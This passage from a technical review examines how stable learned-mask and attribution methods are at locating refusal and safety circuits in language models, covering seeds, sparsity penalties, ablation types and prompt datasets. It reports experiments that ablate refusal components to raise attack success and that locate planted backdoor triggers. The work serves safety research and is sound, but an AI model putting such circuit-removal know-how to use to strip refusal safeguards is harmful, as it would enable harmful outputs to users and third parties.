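A mask can also succeed without retraining. Zhou and colleagues froze a network at its random initial weights and trained only the mask, using randomly sampled switches much as DiscoGP does. The learned mask raised accuracy on MNIST digits from chance, about 10%, to 95.3%, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, the best masks reached 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training, after the researchers gave all the random weights in a layer the same magnitude and scaled them up to compensate for the missing ones.

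Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. They gave every weight a trainable score, kept the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer, and updated the scores with the straight-through estimator, which *SafeSeek* also uses. They applied this to an untrained Wide ResNet-50 in which all weights within a layer had the same magnitude and differed only in sign. The masked network reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with slightly more weights.

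The explanation is the number of masks available. If a random subnetwork has a tiny probability q of doing the task well, and there are S subnetworks to choose from, the chance that none of them works is roughly (1 − q)^S, which becomes negligible as S grows. The masks worked best when they kept 30% to 70% of the weights, which fits this argument because the number of possible subnetworks peaks when half the weights are kept. Wider networks also gave better results, even when the number of kept weights stayed the same.

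The effect does not depend on removing weights. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a method that picks one of several fixed random values for each connection. With two values per connection, it reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST. Selection is a form of training, and given enough options it can produce an ability the network did not have before.

### What carries over to circuits

The chance-level overlap between lottery tickets does not carry over to circuits. Each ticket came from a separate training run, and its mask kept the weights that had grown large in that run. Two circuit searches work on the same trained model, so both can find the same useful components. The above-chance overlaps between circuits are consistent with this explanation.

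The finding that shuffling is harmless also does not carry over to frozen circuits. In a trained model, the weights in a layer do different jobs, and a frozen circuit cannot relearn a job whose weights the mask has dropped. The BERT results before retraining show how badly a random choice of individual weights can perform. Eswar and colleagues found a similar contrast for refusal with their random-row control. Layerwise shuffling is therefore a useful control for circuits. If a shuffled refusal circuit still refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, the search would have found only how many components each layer needs.

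Reordered neurons cannot explain differences between circuits found in the same model, because each neuron there has a fixed position. Reordering matters when comparing separately trained models, where matching neurons by position would make similar circuits look unrelated. It probably matters less for fine-tuned copies of the same model, because a short fine-tuning run is unlikely to rearrange many neurons.

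Redundancy carries over to safety circuits, since BERT's heads and blocks showed it without retraining, and the near-ties between heads are likely to recur. The amount of redundancy is less certain to carry over, because BERT's subnetworks kept about half of the model, while the IOI and refusal circuits keep a few percent or less, which leaves much less room for redundant components.

Mask training may also be sensitive to data order, because it too is gradient descent, with switches in place of weights. Researchers could apply the test for linear mode connectivity to circuits by training two masks from the same starting values with different data orders, then averaging the trainable numbers behind the switches. If the averaged mask worked as well as the two originals, both searches would have reached the same minimum, and the components on which they differ would probably be borderline choices.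 If the loss rose sharply, the searches would have found separate solutions, although these could still compute the behaviour in the same way.

The power of selection carries over as well, and it is the most serious problem for safety circuits. Its size depends on how many masks a search can choose from. For N components and a density d, the number of masks is about 2^(N·H(d)), where

H(d) = −d·log₂ d − (1 − d)·log₂(1 − d).

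The exponent measures the freedom of choice in bits. It is about 61 million for the ImageNet mask, 48,000 for the circuit that Yu and colleagues kept to test refusal in Llama, and 6,400 for an IOI circuit of 1,000 edges. So a circuit search has far less freedom than the searches that built image classifiers from random weights. But refusing is far simpler than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, and Yu and colleagues trained their masks on only 100 examples. A trained chat model also has parts that produce phrases like "I'm sorry", and a mask could connect them in a way that the full model does not.

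A mask can create an ability that generalises to new data, since the accuracies for untrained networks come from images that the search had not used. Transfer to AgentHarm is therefore evidence that a refusal circuit did not just memorise its training prompts, but much weaker evidence that the circuit existed before the search. Removing the circuit from the intact model is more informative, and a search on a copy with randomised weights would show how much selection alone can achieve.

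## Whether random seeds, sparsity penalties and training losses change the circuit

The lottery-ticket experiments changed the network's weights along with the mask. Circuit researchers can repeat a search on one frozen model and change only the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes every random choice in a run, such as the noise on the switches and the order of the examples. Searches repeated this way have produced results ranging from identical circuits to circuits that share less than a third of their edges.

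### Twelve seeds with Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 seeds on each of three GPT-2 small tasks: IOI, completing a year with a later one, and choosing the right pronoun for a named person. The circuits' density and divergence from the full model hardly varied between seeds, but their edges did. For each task, the overlap between two circuits was generally 0.5 to 0.7 across the 66 pairs.

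The method partly guarantees the constant density. If s is the fraction of edges removed so far and t is the target, training adds

λ₁·(t − s) + λ₂·(t − s)²

to the loss and raises the two multipliers while s falls short of t. This pushes every seed towards the same density, whichever edges it removes. The constant divergence is more informative, because nothing forces circuits with different edges to match the model equally well. An unreliable optimiser would have produced a mixture of good and bad circuits. Twelve circuits of nearly equal quality with different edges are evidence that none of them is unique.

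Circuits from different seeds still have a lot in common. The target density for IOI was 2.5%. Random circuits of that density would overlap by 0.013, so the observed overlaps are roughly 40 to 55 times chance. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some edges are vital and others redundant. This fits another of their tests, in which they deleted edges one at a time from a circuit and from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges mattered a little to the circuit and not at all to the model. The circuit may lack backups that the full model has for those edges. Circuits from different seeds may differ mainly on such edges, but the researchers did not check this.

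### Five identical masks

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, found a circuit that did not vary with the random seed. They trained a small transformer on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, such as reversing it, and learned a mask for each operation. For "prepend", which outputs the second of two strings before the first, five seeds gave exactly the same mask. That mask keeps 39% of the neurons, and random circuits of this density would overlap by only 0.24, so the circuit's size does not explain the agreement. They report that the search also converges reliably for the other operations.

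Their training procedure leaves little to chance. Each switch has the value

m = sigmoid(β·s),

where s is its trainable number and β starts at 1 and rises to 100 over the course of training. A switch with s = 0.02 is therefore about half on at the beginning (0.505) and mostly on at the end (0.88). The sigmoid gradually turns into a step, without the random noise that Edge Pruning and DiscoGP add to their switches. All switches also start from the same value, so the main difference between seeds is the order of the training examples. The search went through 16,000 examples 500 times, which should average out most effects of order.

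The setting may matter as much as the procedure. The model has about 58 million parameters, and the mask selects from only about 15,000 neurons. The model also got just 83% of the prepend examples right, which suggests it had little capacity for a second copy of the mechanism.

The circuits were perfectly stable across seeds but still depended on the kind of ablation. When Mondorf and colleagues repeated their searches with zero ablation instead of mean ablation, the masks were again consistent across seeds, but they differed from the mean-ablation masks for the same operation, especially for operations on a single string. The differences remained even where the zero-ablation circuit was highly faithful. A researcher who tried only one kind of ablation would have seen complete agreement across seeds and missed the other circuit. However, the two circuits passed different tests, so this result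 does not show that different circuits can pass the same test.

Mask training can also recover circuits that are known in advance. Tracr compiles a written program into transformer weights, so the model's circuit follows from the program. Edge Pruning recovered the circuits of both compiled programs that Bhaskar and colleagues tried, and Mondorf and colleagues recovered every neuron in four others. Variation between seeds in GPT-2 therefore doesn't show that mask training fails in general. But compiled models are tiny and contain little redundancy, and even in these models the training settings mattered. For a program that reverses a list, Bhaskar and colleagues at first tended to prune too little or too much, and solved the problem by lengthening training to 6,000 steps.

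### Independent searches for refusal

The most direct evidence about safety circuits comes from *SafeEvo*, in which Yu and colleagues searched models that had no safety training but still refused some harmful requests. Each component is one row of a weight matrix in an MLP block, and Llama-3-8B has about 1.05 million of them. For every harmful prompt, the training data supply a refusal and a harmful answer. The search minimises

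loss = −log p_circuit(refusal) − log p_complement(harmful answer) + λ · Σ (average switch value in each matrix),

with λ = 0.05. There is a single mask, so the complement is exactly the set of rows that the circuit leaves out. *SafeSeek*, by contrast, trains a separate mask for the large model that remains. No term in the loss compares the circuit with the full model's own output. The target is a set of ready-made refusals, including refusals of requests that the base model would have answered.

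Circuits from independent searches at the same checkpoint had an average overlap of 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share 41% of their rows (2 × 0.26 / 1.26). Yu and colleagues report circuit densities of 0.74% to 0.80%. Random circuits with a density of 0.75% would have an overlap of 0.0038, so 0.26 is about 69 times chance. The Llama circuit has 10,376 rows, which is 0.99% of all the rows searched. The lower published densities may be shares of parameters instead. At a density of 0.99%, an overlap of 0.26 is 52 times chance. Relative to chance, the refusal circuits agree about as well as the IOI circuits from Edge Pruning, although they share a smaller fraction of their members.

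An average overlap of 0.26 could arise in very different ways. At one extreme, 41% of each circuit could be a fixed core, with the rest picked almost at random from the whole model. At the other, there could be no core, and each search would draw its 10,376 rows from the same pool of about 25,000, with each row in the pool having a 41% chance of selection. Ten searches would easily distinguish these cases, because about 4,200 rows would appear in every circuit in the first case and only about four in the second. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared rows may support basic language ability, but they do not report how often each row recurs.

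The paper also does not state how many independent searches were run or what differed between them. Its appendix lists one search seed for each model, and its detailed scores cover one circuit per model. It claims that all the independent circuits reproduce refusal but does not report results for each one.

Another possible reason for the low overlap is that the searches were short. The search settings in the appendix call for 100 prompts in batches of four, stopping after two passes, or 50 updates. If the independent searches used the same settings, each used 200 examples, counting repeats, compared with eight million in the prepend search. With a learning rate of 0.01, 50 updates can move a switch's trainable number by roughly 0.5. These numbers all started at 0.2, and the Llama circuit consists of the rows whose numbers ended at 0.496 or above, so the numbers for the chosen rows are mostly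 between 0.5 and 0.7.

That range is narrow for 10,376 rows, and the search stored the numbers in a 16-bit format with only about 50 distinct values in that range, so each value was shared by about 200 rows on average. Many rows must have been tied or nearly tied at the cut-off, and a different order of examples could have moved them across it. Some of the variation may therefore reflect an unfinished ranking of the rows rather than several complete refusal mechanisms. Longer searches would test this, because overlap should rise with training if near-ties are the cause.

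### Searches that start from an earlier circuit

Yu and colleagues also followed the circuit while they trained Llama-3-8B to refuse. They repeated the search at about 20 checkpoints, starting each time from the previous checkpoint's circuit. Overlap between neighbouring checkpoints' circuits fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78. The base model's circuit had an overlap of about 0.60 with circuits from several steps later, meaning they shared 75% of their rows. They conclude that refusal circuits drift gradually during safety training.

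Much of the continuity comes from where a search starts, which seems to affect the result more than this amount of safety training does. Independent searches on one unchanged model overlap by 0.26, while linked searches overlap by 0.60 even after the model has changed.

It is harder to tell how much of the drift comes from the model, because each new search updates the mask again and could change the circuit even if the weights stayed the same. Repeating the linked searches 20 times on a single checkpoint would measure the drift caused by the search alone, but the paper reports no such control. If the overlap fell to 0.60 there too, the drift would come from the search. The independent searches also provide a baseline for other comparisons. For example, an overlap of 0.26 between searches run from scratch before and after fine-tuning would not be evidence that fine-tuning had changed the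 circuit.

### What the sparsity penalty changes

Mondorf and colleagues varied λ, the penalty for each component kept, on two operations (copying a string and repeating it twice). They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's.

| λ | Copy: density | Copy: faithfulness | Repeat: density | Repeat: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 0.228 | 1.7% | 0.106 |
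| 0.001 | 10.5% | 0.833 | 13.5% | 0.734 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3% | 0.943 | 19.9% | 0.951 |
| 0.00001 | 16.2% | 0.992 | 32.4% | 0.982 |
| 0.000001 | 29.8% | 0.999 | 64.8% | 0.994 |

For both operations, the size of the circuit depends on how faithful it has to be. Raising faithfulness on the copy task from 0.992 to 0.999 takes nearly twice as many neurons, and a similar gain on the repeat task doubles the circuit to almost two thirds of the model. A claim that a behaviour depends on 1% of a model is therefore incomplete unless it includes the faithfulness the researcher required.

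The choice of sparsity penalty λ would be fairly harmless if lowering it only added components to the circuit, because the smaller circuit would then be the most important part of the larger one. Circuits chosen by attribution score are always nested in this way, since each consists of the top components in the same ranking. Circuits found by learned masks are guaranteed to be nested only if each component's contribution doesn't depend on which others are on. Each component would then have its own threshold and would stay in the circuit for every λ below it.

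When components depend on one another, lowering the penalty can replace the circuit altogether. Suppose that an empty circuit has a divergence of 1 from the full model. Component P alone reduces this to 0.3, while Q, R and S together reduce it to 0 but do nothing unless all three are present. The best total losses are then:

- empty circuit: 1
- P: 0.3 + λ
- Q, R and S: 3λ

When the sparsity penalty λ is between 0.15 and 0.7, the best circuit is P. Below 0.15, the best circuit is Q, R and S, which shares no components with P. Each search would have found the best circuit for its penalty, but a researcher who looked only at P would have missed Q, R and S, which reproduce the model exactly.

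IoU is lower when circuits differ in size, even if one contains the other, so a better measure of nesting is the number of shared components divided by the size of the smaller circuit. This ratio is 1 for nested circuits, and its expected value for random circuits is the density of the larger circuit. Mondorf and colleagues use it to compare circuits for different operations, but they do not report it for different values of λ.

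Neither *SafeSeek* nor *SafeEvo* reports how its safety circuits change with the sparsity penalty, λ. In *SafeEvo*, λ does not directly set the size of the circuits used in the main ablation tests, because Yu and colleagues ranked the rows by their trainable numbers and kept a fixed count from the top. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they used a circuit of 9,972 rows in the ablation tests and one of 3,594 rows for fine-tuning, both found in the same untuned model. The smaller circuit would be part of the larger one if both came from the same ranking, but *SafeEvo* does not report whether they did.

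### Matching every word or only the answer

The fidelity term can have a larger effect than the seed. Edge Pruning normally compares the circuit's probabilities with the full model's across the whole vocabulary, while DiscoGP scores only the answer to the task. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with each kind of loss and recorded the lowest overlap between any two seeds. The table adds the overlap expected by chance, calculated from the average number of edges.

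| Task and loss | Average edges | Lowest overlap | Chance overlap | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, all words | 499 | 0.34 | 0.008 | 97.0% |
| IOI, answer only | 320 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 98.7% |
| Docstring, all words | 3,428 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 88.3% |
| Docstring, answer only | 1,749 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 99.8% |

On IOI, the lowest overlap between circuits from different seeds falls from about 44 times chance when they are trained on all words to about 13 times chance when they are trained only on the answer. The two sets of circuits differ far too little in size to explain this. A more likely reason is that matching all words is a stricter requirement. After "John gave a drink to", the full model gives some probability to words such as "the" and "her" as well as "Mary". A circuit trained on all words has to reproduce those probabilities, while a circuit trained only on the answer just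 has to favour "Mary". Fewer sets of edges can meet the stricter requirement, so different seeds are more likely to produce similar circuits.

Chen and colleagues call the higher agreement "seeming algorithmic stability", because the extra edges preserve the model's general output and not the computation specific to the task. This fairly describes the Docstring result, where the circuits trained on all words are twice as large and less accurate. But preserving the model's other predictions is also part of being faithful to it, so whether the extra edges belong in the circuit depends on what the researcher wants to explain. They are a distraction when studying how the model picks a name, but leaving them out could mislead a researcher who wants to predict what the model will do when someone edits the circuit.

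The lowest overlap also exaggerates the typical disagreement, because it comes from the most different pair of circuits. All the answer-only IOI circuits together contain 644 edges, about twice as many as an average circuit and 2% of the model's edges, so the searches still select from a small common pool.

The refusal loss in *SafeEvo* resembles the answer-only loss. At each step it rewards the next word of one specific refusal, regardless of how the model distributes probability over other words. This could explain some of the disagreement between the circuits in *SafeEvo*. A search that matched the full distribution of an already safety-trained model would probably find more consistent circuits, although this prediction is based on only two small tasks in GPT-2.

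### The same threshold under two kinds of ablation

ACDC uses no random noise, but the order in which it tests the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled this order repeatedly on IOI, keeping the deletion threshold the same. With interchange ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges (about half the average) appeared in every run. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, and 302 (about a seventh) appeared in every run.

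Zero ablation produces larger circuits because it usually disturbs the model more, so more edges exceed the threshold. Agreement may be lower because many of the additional edges carry general information that has several routes through the model. The larger circuits were no better at the task, averaging 87.5% accuracy compared with 90.8% for the smaller ones.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of ablation on stability, because circuit size changed too. A fairer test would adjust the threshold until the circuits were the same size. Still, the same threshold can give a compact, fairly repeatable circuit under one kind of ablation and a much larger, less repeatable one under another. The refusal circuits in *SafeSeek* and *SafeEvo* come from zero ablation, which was the less stable kind in this experiment.

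### Heads, neurons and the hard threshold

The type of component masked also affects where refusal appears to be. In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues removed refusal from Llama with several kinds of mask. The attack success rates in the table were measured after removal. The original model scored 69.7% on MMLU. "Neurons only" includes neurons in both attention and MLP blocks.

| Switches | Components removed | Attack success, search dataset | Attack success, AgentHarm | MMLU |
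|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| Neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |
| Heads only | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Heads and MLP neurons, no hard threshold | 0.20% of heads, 2.72% of neurons | 21.1% | 12.5% | 57.2% |

Judging by the heads-only mask alone, refusal depends on about 91 heads and is closely tied to general ability. The neurons-only mask supports nearly the opposite conclusion, since removing far fewer parameters abolishes refusal more completely and does less damage. The pattern is similar but weaker for backdoors. On unseen data, the trigger still worked 14.4% of the time after 3.61% of heads were removed, compared with 0.4% after 0.42% of neurons were removed.

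The differences in the table could come from the training choices as well as from the components themselves, because the researchers changed the penalties along with the component type. For refusal, the neurons-only search used a penalty weight of 1 throughout, while the mixed search used 3 for heads and 0.5 for MLP neurons. The heads-only search also put a high weight on producing harmful answers and did not train the small refusal circuit at all.

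Yu and colleagues describe the resulting subgraphs as similar, but the published evidence is about how the subgraphs behave. They do not report how many neurons the mixed mask and the neurons-only mask have in common, which anyone with the saved masks could calculate in seconds. If the two searches chose mostly the same MLP neurons, the finding would not depend much on whether heads were also available.

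The search without the hard threshold chose few heads and many neurons, the reverse of the original mixed search. The resulting model still refused most harmful requests and lost 12.5 points on MMLU, so the search failed and is not evidence for a second refusal circuit. It does show that the way a method turns soft switches into hard ones can change the size and make-up of the result.

### Repeating the search and retraining the model

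Almost all of these experiments kept the model's weights fixed. Retraining the model is a separate issue, but "seed" can refer to the circuit search, the model's training, or both. *SafeEvo*, for example, reports error margins over four seeds, but those seeds vary the fine-tuning of a circuit, not the search that found it. In the BERT experiments by Prasanna and colleagues, each seed changed both the model and the choice of heads.

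Finding different circuits in different searches on one model can be evidence against uniqueness. But if circuits differ only between retrained models, each model could still have a unique circuit. For example, the prepend search gave identical masks for one set of weights, but a retrained copy of that model might perform the operation with entirely different neurons.

Comparing overlaps within and between models would separate the effect of retraining from the instability of the search. Suppose researchers train five models and search each one five times. Let w be the average overlap between searches on the same model and b the average overlap between searches on different models. If b is about equal to w, retraining has no visible effect beyond the instability of the search. If b is much lower than w, the circuit depends on the training run. In *SafeEvo*, w is 0.26, so b can be at most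 0.26 lower, and a difference would be hard to detect until the search becomes more stable.

Backdoors are convenient for testing this. *SafeSeek* used only 1,000 examples for fine-tuning, so researchers could plant the same backdoor several times in copies of one model. They could then compare neurons by position, without matching them first.

### An experiment on one refusal model

One experiment could measure the effects of the seed, the penalty, the loss and the ablation together with a moderate amount of compute. A mask search in *SafeSeek* takes about 30 minutes on one GPU. Running twenty seeds for every combination of three penalties, two losses (the full distribution and the refusal text alone) and two kinds of ablation (zero and interchange) would require 240 searches, or about 120 GPU-hours.

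Every search should use the same model, training prompts and starting values, so that a seed changes only the noise and the order of the examples. Each search should run until the loss on separate prompts stops improving. Some searches should continue for ten times as long, to show whether the circuits disagree because training stopped early. The researchers would then test all the circuits on one set of new harmful and harmless prompts, using both kinds of ablation, and set aside any circuits that fail.

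For the circuits that pass, the main result should be how often each component appears across the 20 seeds. Average overlap can be the same whether all the circuits share a fixed core or each draws different components from a shared pool. These frequencies should be compared with those from random circuits that have the same number of components in each weight matrix, because real circuits may concentrate in certain layers and so overlap more by chance. For circuits found with different sparsity penalties, the share of the smaller circuit's components that also appear in the larger one would show whether the circuits are nested.

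If longer training raised the overlap from 0.26 to nearly 1, the low figure in *SafeEvo* would mostly be due to short searches. If the overlap stayed low and all the circuits still passed the tests, refusal in that model would have no unique circuit under those tests. If different seeds gave similar circuits within each setting but the circuits changed between settings, as they did between mean and zero ablation in the string-editing model, papers reporting a refusal circuit would need to state the loss, penalty and ablation that produced it.

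## Whether the choice of data changes a safety circuit

Most of the seed experiments repeated a search on the same prompts, but the choice of prompts could matter as much as the seed. *SafeSeek* and *SafeEvo* each searched for refusal with about 100 examples, and another hundred might have led to a different circuit. Researchers have so far tested the effect of prompt choice mainly on methods that score components, so the results may not fully apply to learned masks.

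### Ten datasets and four methods

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran four published methods on ten datasets of harmful requests. They use the term "safety region" for the set of components that a method returns. They argue that a useful region must affect safety when changed, leave other abilities intact, and be the same whichever harmful dataset is used to find it. Earlier papers had tested the first two properties to some extent but not the third.

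The methods look for different kinds of component:

- SNIP and Wanda, which the paper counts as one method, score single weights. SNIP estimates how much a weight affects the loss, and Wanda how much it affects the output. Each keeps the top few percent of every weight matrix.
- SafeNeuron scores whole rows and columns of weight matrices by how much removing them changes the model's internal state. It keeps those that rank near the top consistently across the harmful requests.
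- NLSR trains small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA) that make the model safer, then keeps the largest 20% of their values.
- SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers.

For each method, one dataset came from its inventors and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers about harmful topics. Each dataset mixed several kinds of harm. The table gives the range across models and cut-offs for the three methods that returned regions to compare, and lists SNIP and Wanda separately.

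| Method | Joint overlap of ten regions | After removing parts used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

These overlaps are measured across ten sets at once, so they are lower than pairwise overlaps would be. When SNIP kept 1% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ten-way overlap was 0.29. For ten sets of equal size, that requires an average pairwise overlap of at least 0.50. The refusal masks in *SafeEvo*, which keep a similar fraction of a model's rows, had a pairwise overlap of only 0.26. SNIP regions from different datasets therefore agree better than independently trained masks for a single model. One reason is that SNIP's scoring involves no random search, so the same data always give the same region.

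The 0.01 comes from NLSR on Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues describe it as strong dependence on the dataset. But NLSR trains its own add-on weights, so each dataset requires a new training run, as with lottery tickets. The figure is therefore weak evidence about where Mistral's existing safety behaviour is located.

SafeLayer gave no regions to compare. Its first stage finds the layers where a model's internal states for harmful and ordinary questions start to diverge, and this pattern was similar on all ten datasets. The second stage tries to find the exact boundaries of the block of safety layers by rescaling the weights in a range of layers, extending the range one layer at a time, and counting how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refuses.

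The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues counted them with keyword lists and with GPT-4, whose labels agreed closely with a human's. Neither method reproduced the published results. On two new sets of harmless questions, the refusal counts for Llama 2 had several peaks, which does not fit a single block of layers. The models seem to separate harmful from ordinary questions in their middle layers regardless of the data, but the boundaries of a "safety block" depend on which questions are used.

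### What the ten regions share

Some weights matter for every request, harmful or not. Li and colleagues ran the same methods on ordinary instructions to find these weights, then subtracted them from each safety region. This reduced the joint overlap for SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.62 to 0.16.

The size of that drop implies that at least 88% of the neurons common to all ten regions were also important for ordinary instructions. Before the subtraction, these common neurons were a fraction 0.62 of all the neurons in the ten regions combined. If the subtraction removed only common neurons, and they were a fraction x of the combined total, then (0.62 − x)/(1 − x) = 0.16. This gives x of about 0.55, which is 88% of the common neurons. If the subtraction also removed other neurons, x must be larger. The same calculation for SNIP, whose overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18 in this model, gives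 at least 46%.

The most repeatable part of a safety region is therefore largely general-purpose. *SafeEvo* similarly suggests that the rows shared between refusal masks support basic language ability. This is also a concern for the safeguard by Liu, Fu and Ho, which protects only features that appeared for all three of their prompt sets. Keeping only the shared features removes those tied to one prompt set's vocabulary, but it may favour features that the model uses for everything.

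Subtraction may remove some neurons that are a real part of how refusal works, since a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. The remaining neurons probably also include more borderline cases, where small differences in the data determine whether a neuron is kept. Li and colleagues measured only overlap and left the effect on behaviour to future work, so the regions could differ and still do the same job, as circuits for copying rare and common words did.

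### New samples and new sources

Most of the disagreement may come from changing the source of the data, not from drawing a new sample. Li and colleagues added datasets one at a time for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after subtracting the general-purpose neurons. When they started with the dataset from SafeNeuron's inventors, the joint overlap seemed to level off, and the last sample from PKU-SafeRLHF lowered it by 3.3%. When they reversed the order, the inventors' dataset came last and lowered the overlap by 23.7%. A researcher who drew every sample from one collection would have concluded that the region was nearly stable.

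They also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, the closer two datasets were in meaning, the more their regions overlapped, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda results rest on just ten pairs of datasets, drawn from five categories, and SNIP's correlations on the smaller Llama model were not statistically significant. The SNIP and Wanda regions plausibly depend in part on the topic of the prompts, but the evidence is weak.

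### Why NeST found higher overlap

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement. The method strengthens refusal by retraining a small number of neurons. To choose them, it records how strongly each MLP neuron responds to harmful and harmless prompts. It then trains a linear probe, a classifier that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt using a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. In each layer, it keeps the neurons with unusually high weights.

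When the researchers swapped one set of harmful prompts for another, the chosen neurons overlapped by 0.90 on average across ten models, and by more than 0.90 in six of them. When they changed only the random seed for training the probe, the average overlap was 0.77, with a low of 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Surprisingly, new data changed the result less than a new seed did, probably because the dataset comparison reused the same seed. The researchers kept the rest of the probing set-up fixed, which likely included the seed. Pruning masks also agreed more when researchers fixed part of the randomness, even for different datasets. If both the data and the seed had changed, the overlap would probably have been 0.77 or lower. A layer has thousands of neurons, so many different weightings may separate the prompts about equally well, and the seed would affect which one the probe finds.

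The gap between NeST and the ten-dataset study is also smaller than it looks. If every search draws on the same pool of neurons and picks each with the same probability, a pairwise overlap of 0.90 corresponds to a ten-way overlap of about 0.6, which is within the range for Wanda and SafeNeuron before subtraction. NeST still looks more stable than the regions after subtraction, which are arguably the fairer comparison because NeST also tries to exclude general-purpose neurons.

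The harmless prompts may account for some of that difference. Behrouzi and colleagues used the same harmless prompts in both searches, taken from a collection of reasoning problems. A neuron that responds to short, blunt requests but not to reasoning problems could therefore score highly with either harmful dataset. Even if searches repeatedly find the same neurons for recognising harmful prompts, they may not find the same circuit for refusing them, because recognition and refusal are different tasks.

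### How averaging and cut-offs amplify small differences

Different data can produce a different circuit even when the model, method and type of prompt stay the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) trace this problem through the steps of a score-based search. Such a search measures each edge's effect for each prompt, averages the effects, and keeps the edges whose average is above a cut-off.

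Intervening on every edge of GPT-2 small for every prompt gave exact measurements of each edge's effect. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With the faster estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to variation already in the model.

Averaging over n prompts reduces the noise by a factor of √n but doesn't remove it, so a different sample of prompts can move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit. Suppose an edge's true average is 5% above the cut-off, and its standard deviation across prompts equals its average. With 100 prompts, the measured average has a standard error of about 10%, so the edge is included only about 68% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, it is nearly always included. Edges far from the cut-off are classified the same way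 with either number of prompts, but in a large graph many edges can be close to it.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated whole searches with EAP-IG on three tasks and three models. When they resampled the original dataset with replacement (a bootstrap), circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average. The overlap was 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to new wording even though individual edges fluctuate.

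That conclusion needs better support. A bootstrap simulates drawing a new dataset of the same size, so circuits should vary about as much across bootstrap samples as across fresh datasets. The gap suggests that the datasets differed in some other way. The paraphrasing average also leaves out one of the three tasks.

Many of the circuits also matched the full model poorly. Under the bootstrap, they gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average, so the differences between circuits are weak evidence that the model has several good ones. Méloux and colleagues likewise caution that instability does not prove that more than one valid circuit exists.

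Learned masks average over prompts during training rather than in a separate step, since each update follows the average gradient over a batch, and rounding at 0.5 acts as a cut-off. In *SafeEvo*, thousands of rows ended training just above the cut-off, where a modest change of prompts could have changed which ones were kept. Training the switches jointly is another possible source of instability, because losing one component can make a different one worth keeping.

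Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap datasets is above 0.8. Using one threshold for all circuit sizes is convenient, but large circuits overlap far more by chance than small ones.

### Changed names and changed templates

Collecting more data can fix sampling noise, but it can't fix a model that handles different prompts in different ways. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three kinds of variance in EAP-IG. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* defines them as follows:

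- Resampling variance is the change in the circuit when the prompts are a new batch of the same kind.
- Rephrasing variance is the change when someone rewords the prompts.
- Sample-wise variance is the spread in how well one circuit matches the model on individual prompts.

The paper addresses the first with CEAP, an improved version of EAP-IG that substantially reduces resampling variance. It offers no such fix for the second, because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. It considers the third mostly harmless, since extremely poor scores often come from how the measure is defined.

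The paper also argues that no circuit can fully explain a task that people can phrase in countless ways. This may be too pessimistic, because circuits for different templates could share a working core, and a researcher could add the edges that a new template needs. But the concern matters in practice for refusal, because a jailbreak is often a familiar request in an unfamiliar template. A mask trained on plain requests may leave out components that the model needs to refuse a role-play version.

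Changing only the names in a fixed template can alter the circuit. Chen and colleagues tested this for IOI with EAP, which has no random seed. The circuits differed, although the task is the same whether the people are John and Mary or Alice and Bob. Their overlap fell as the researchers kept more edges, even though larger circuits overlap more by chance. The highest-ranked edges were evidently more repeatable than those further down, where many scores are probably close together.

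Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a privileged mechanism. However, a small stable core surrounded by weights with nearly tied scores would produce the same pattern, so the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The pattern also did not hold for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the joint overlap rose from 0.29 to 0.42 as the cut-off loosened from 1% to 9% of the weights.

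### A guarantee against small changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to build stability into the search. Their procedure can wrap around any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what is left.
2. Repeat this many times (they use 1,000) and count how often each component appears.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and reject it if it is absent from more than τ of them. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out.

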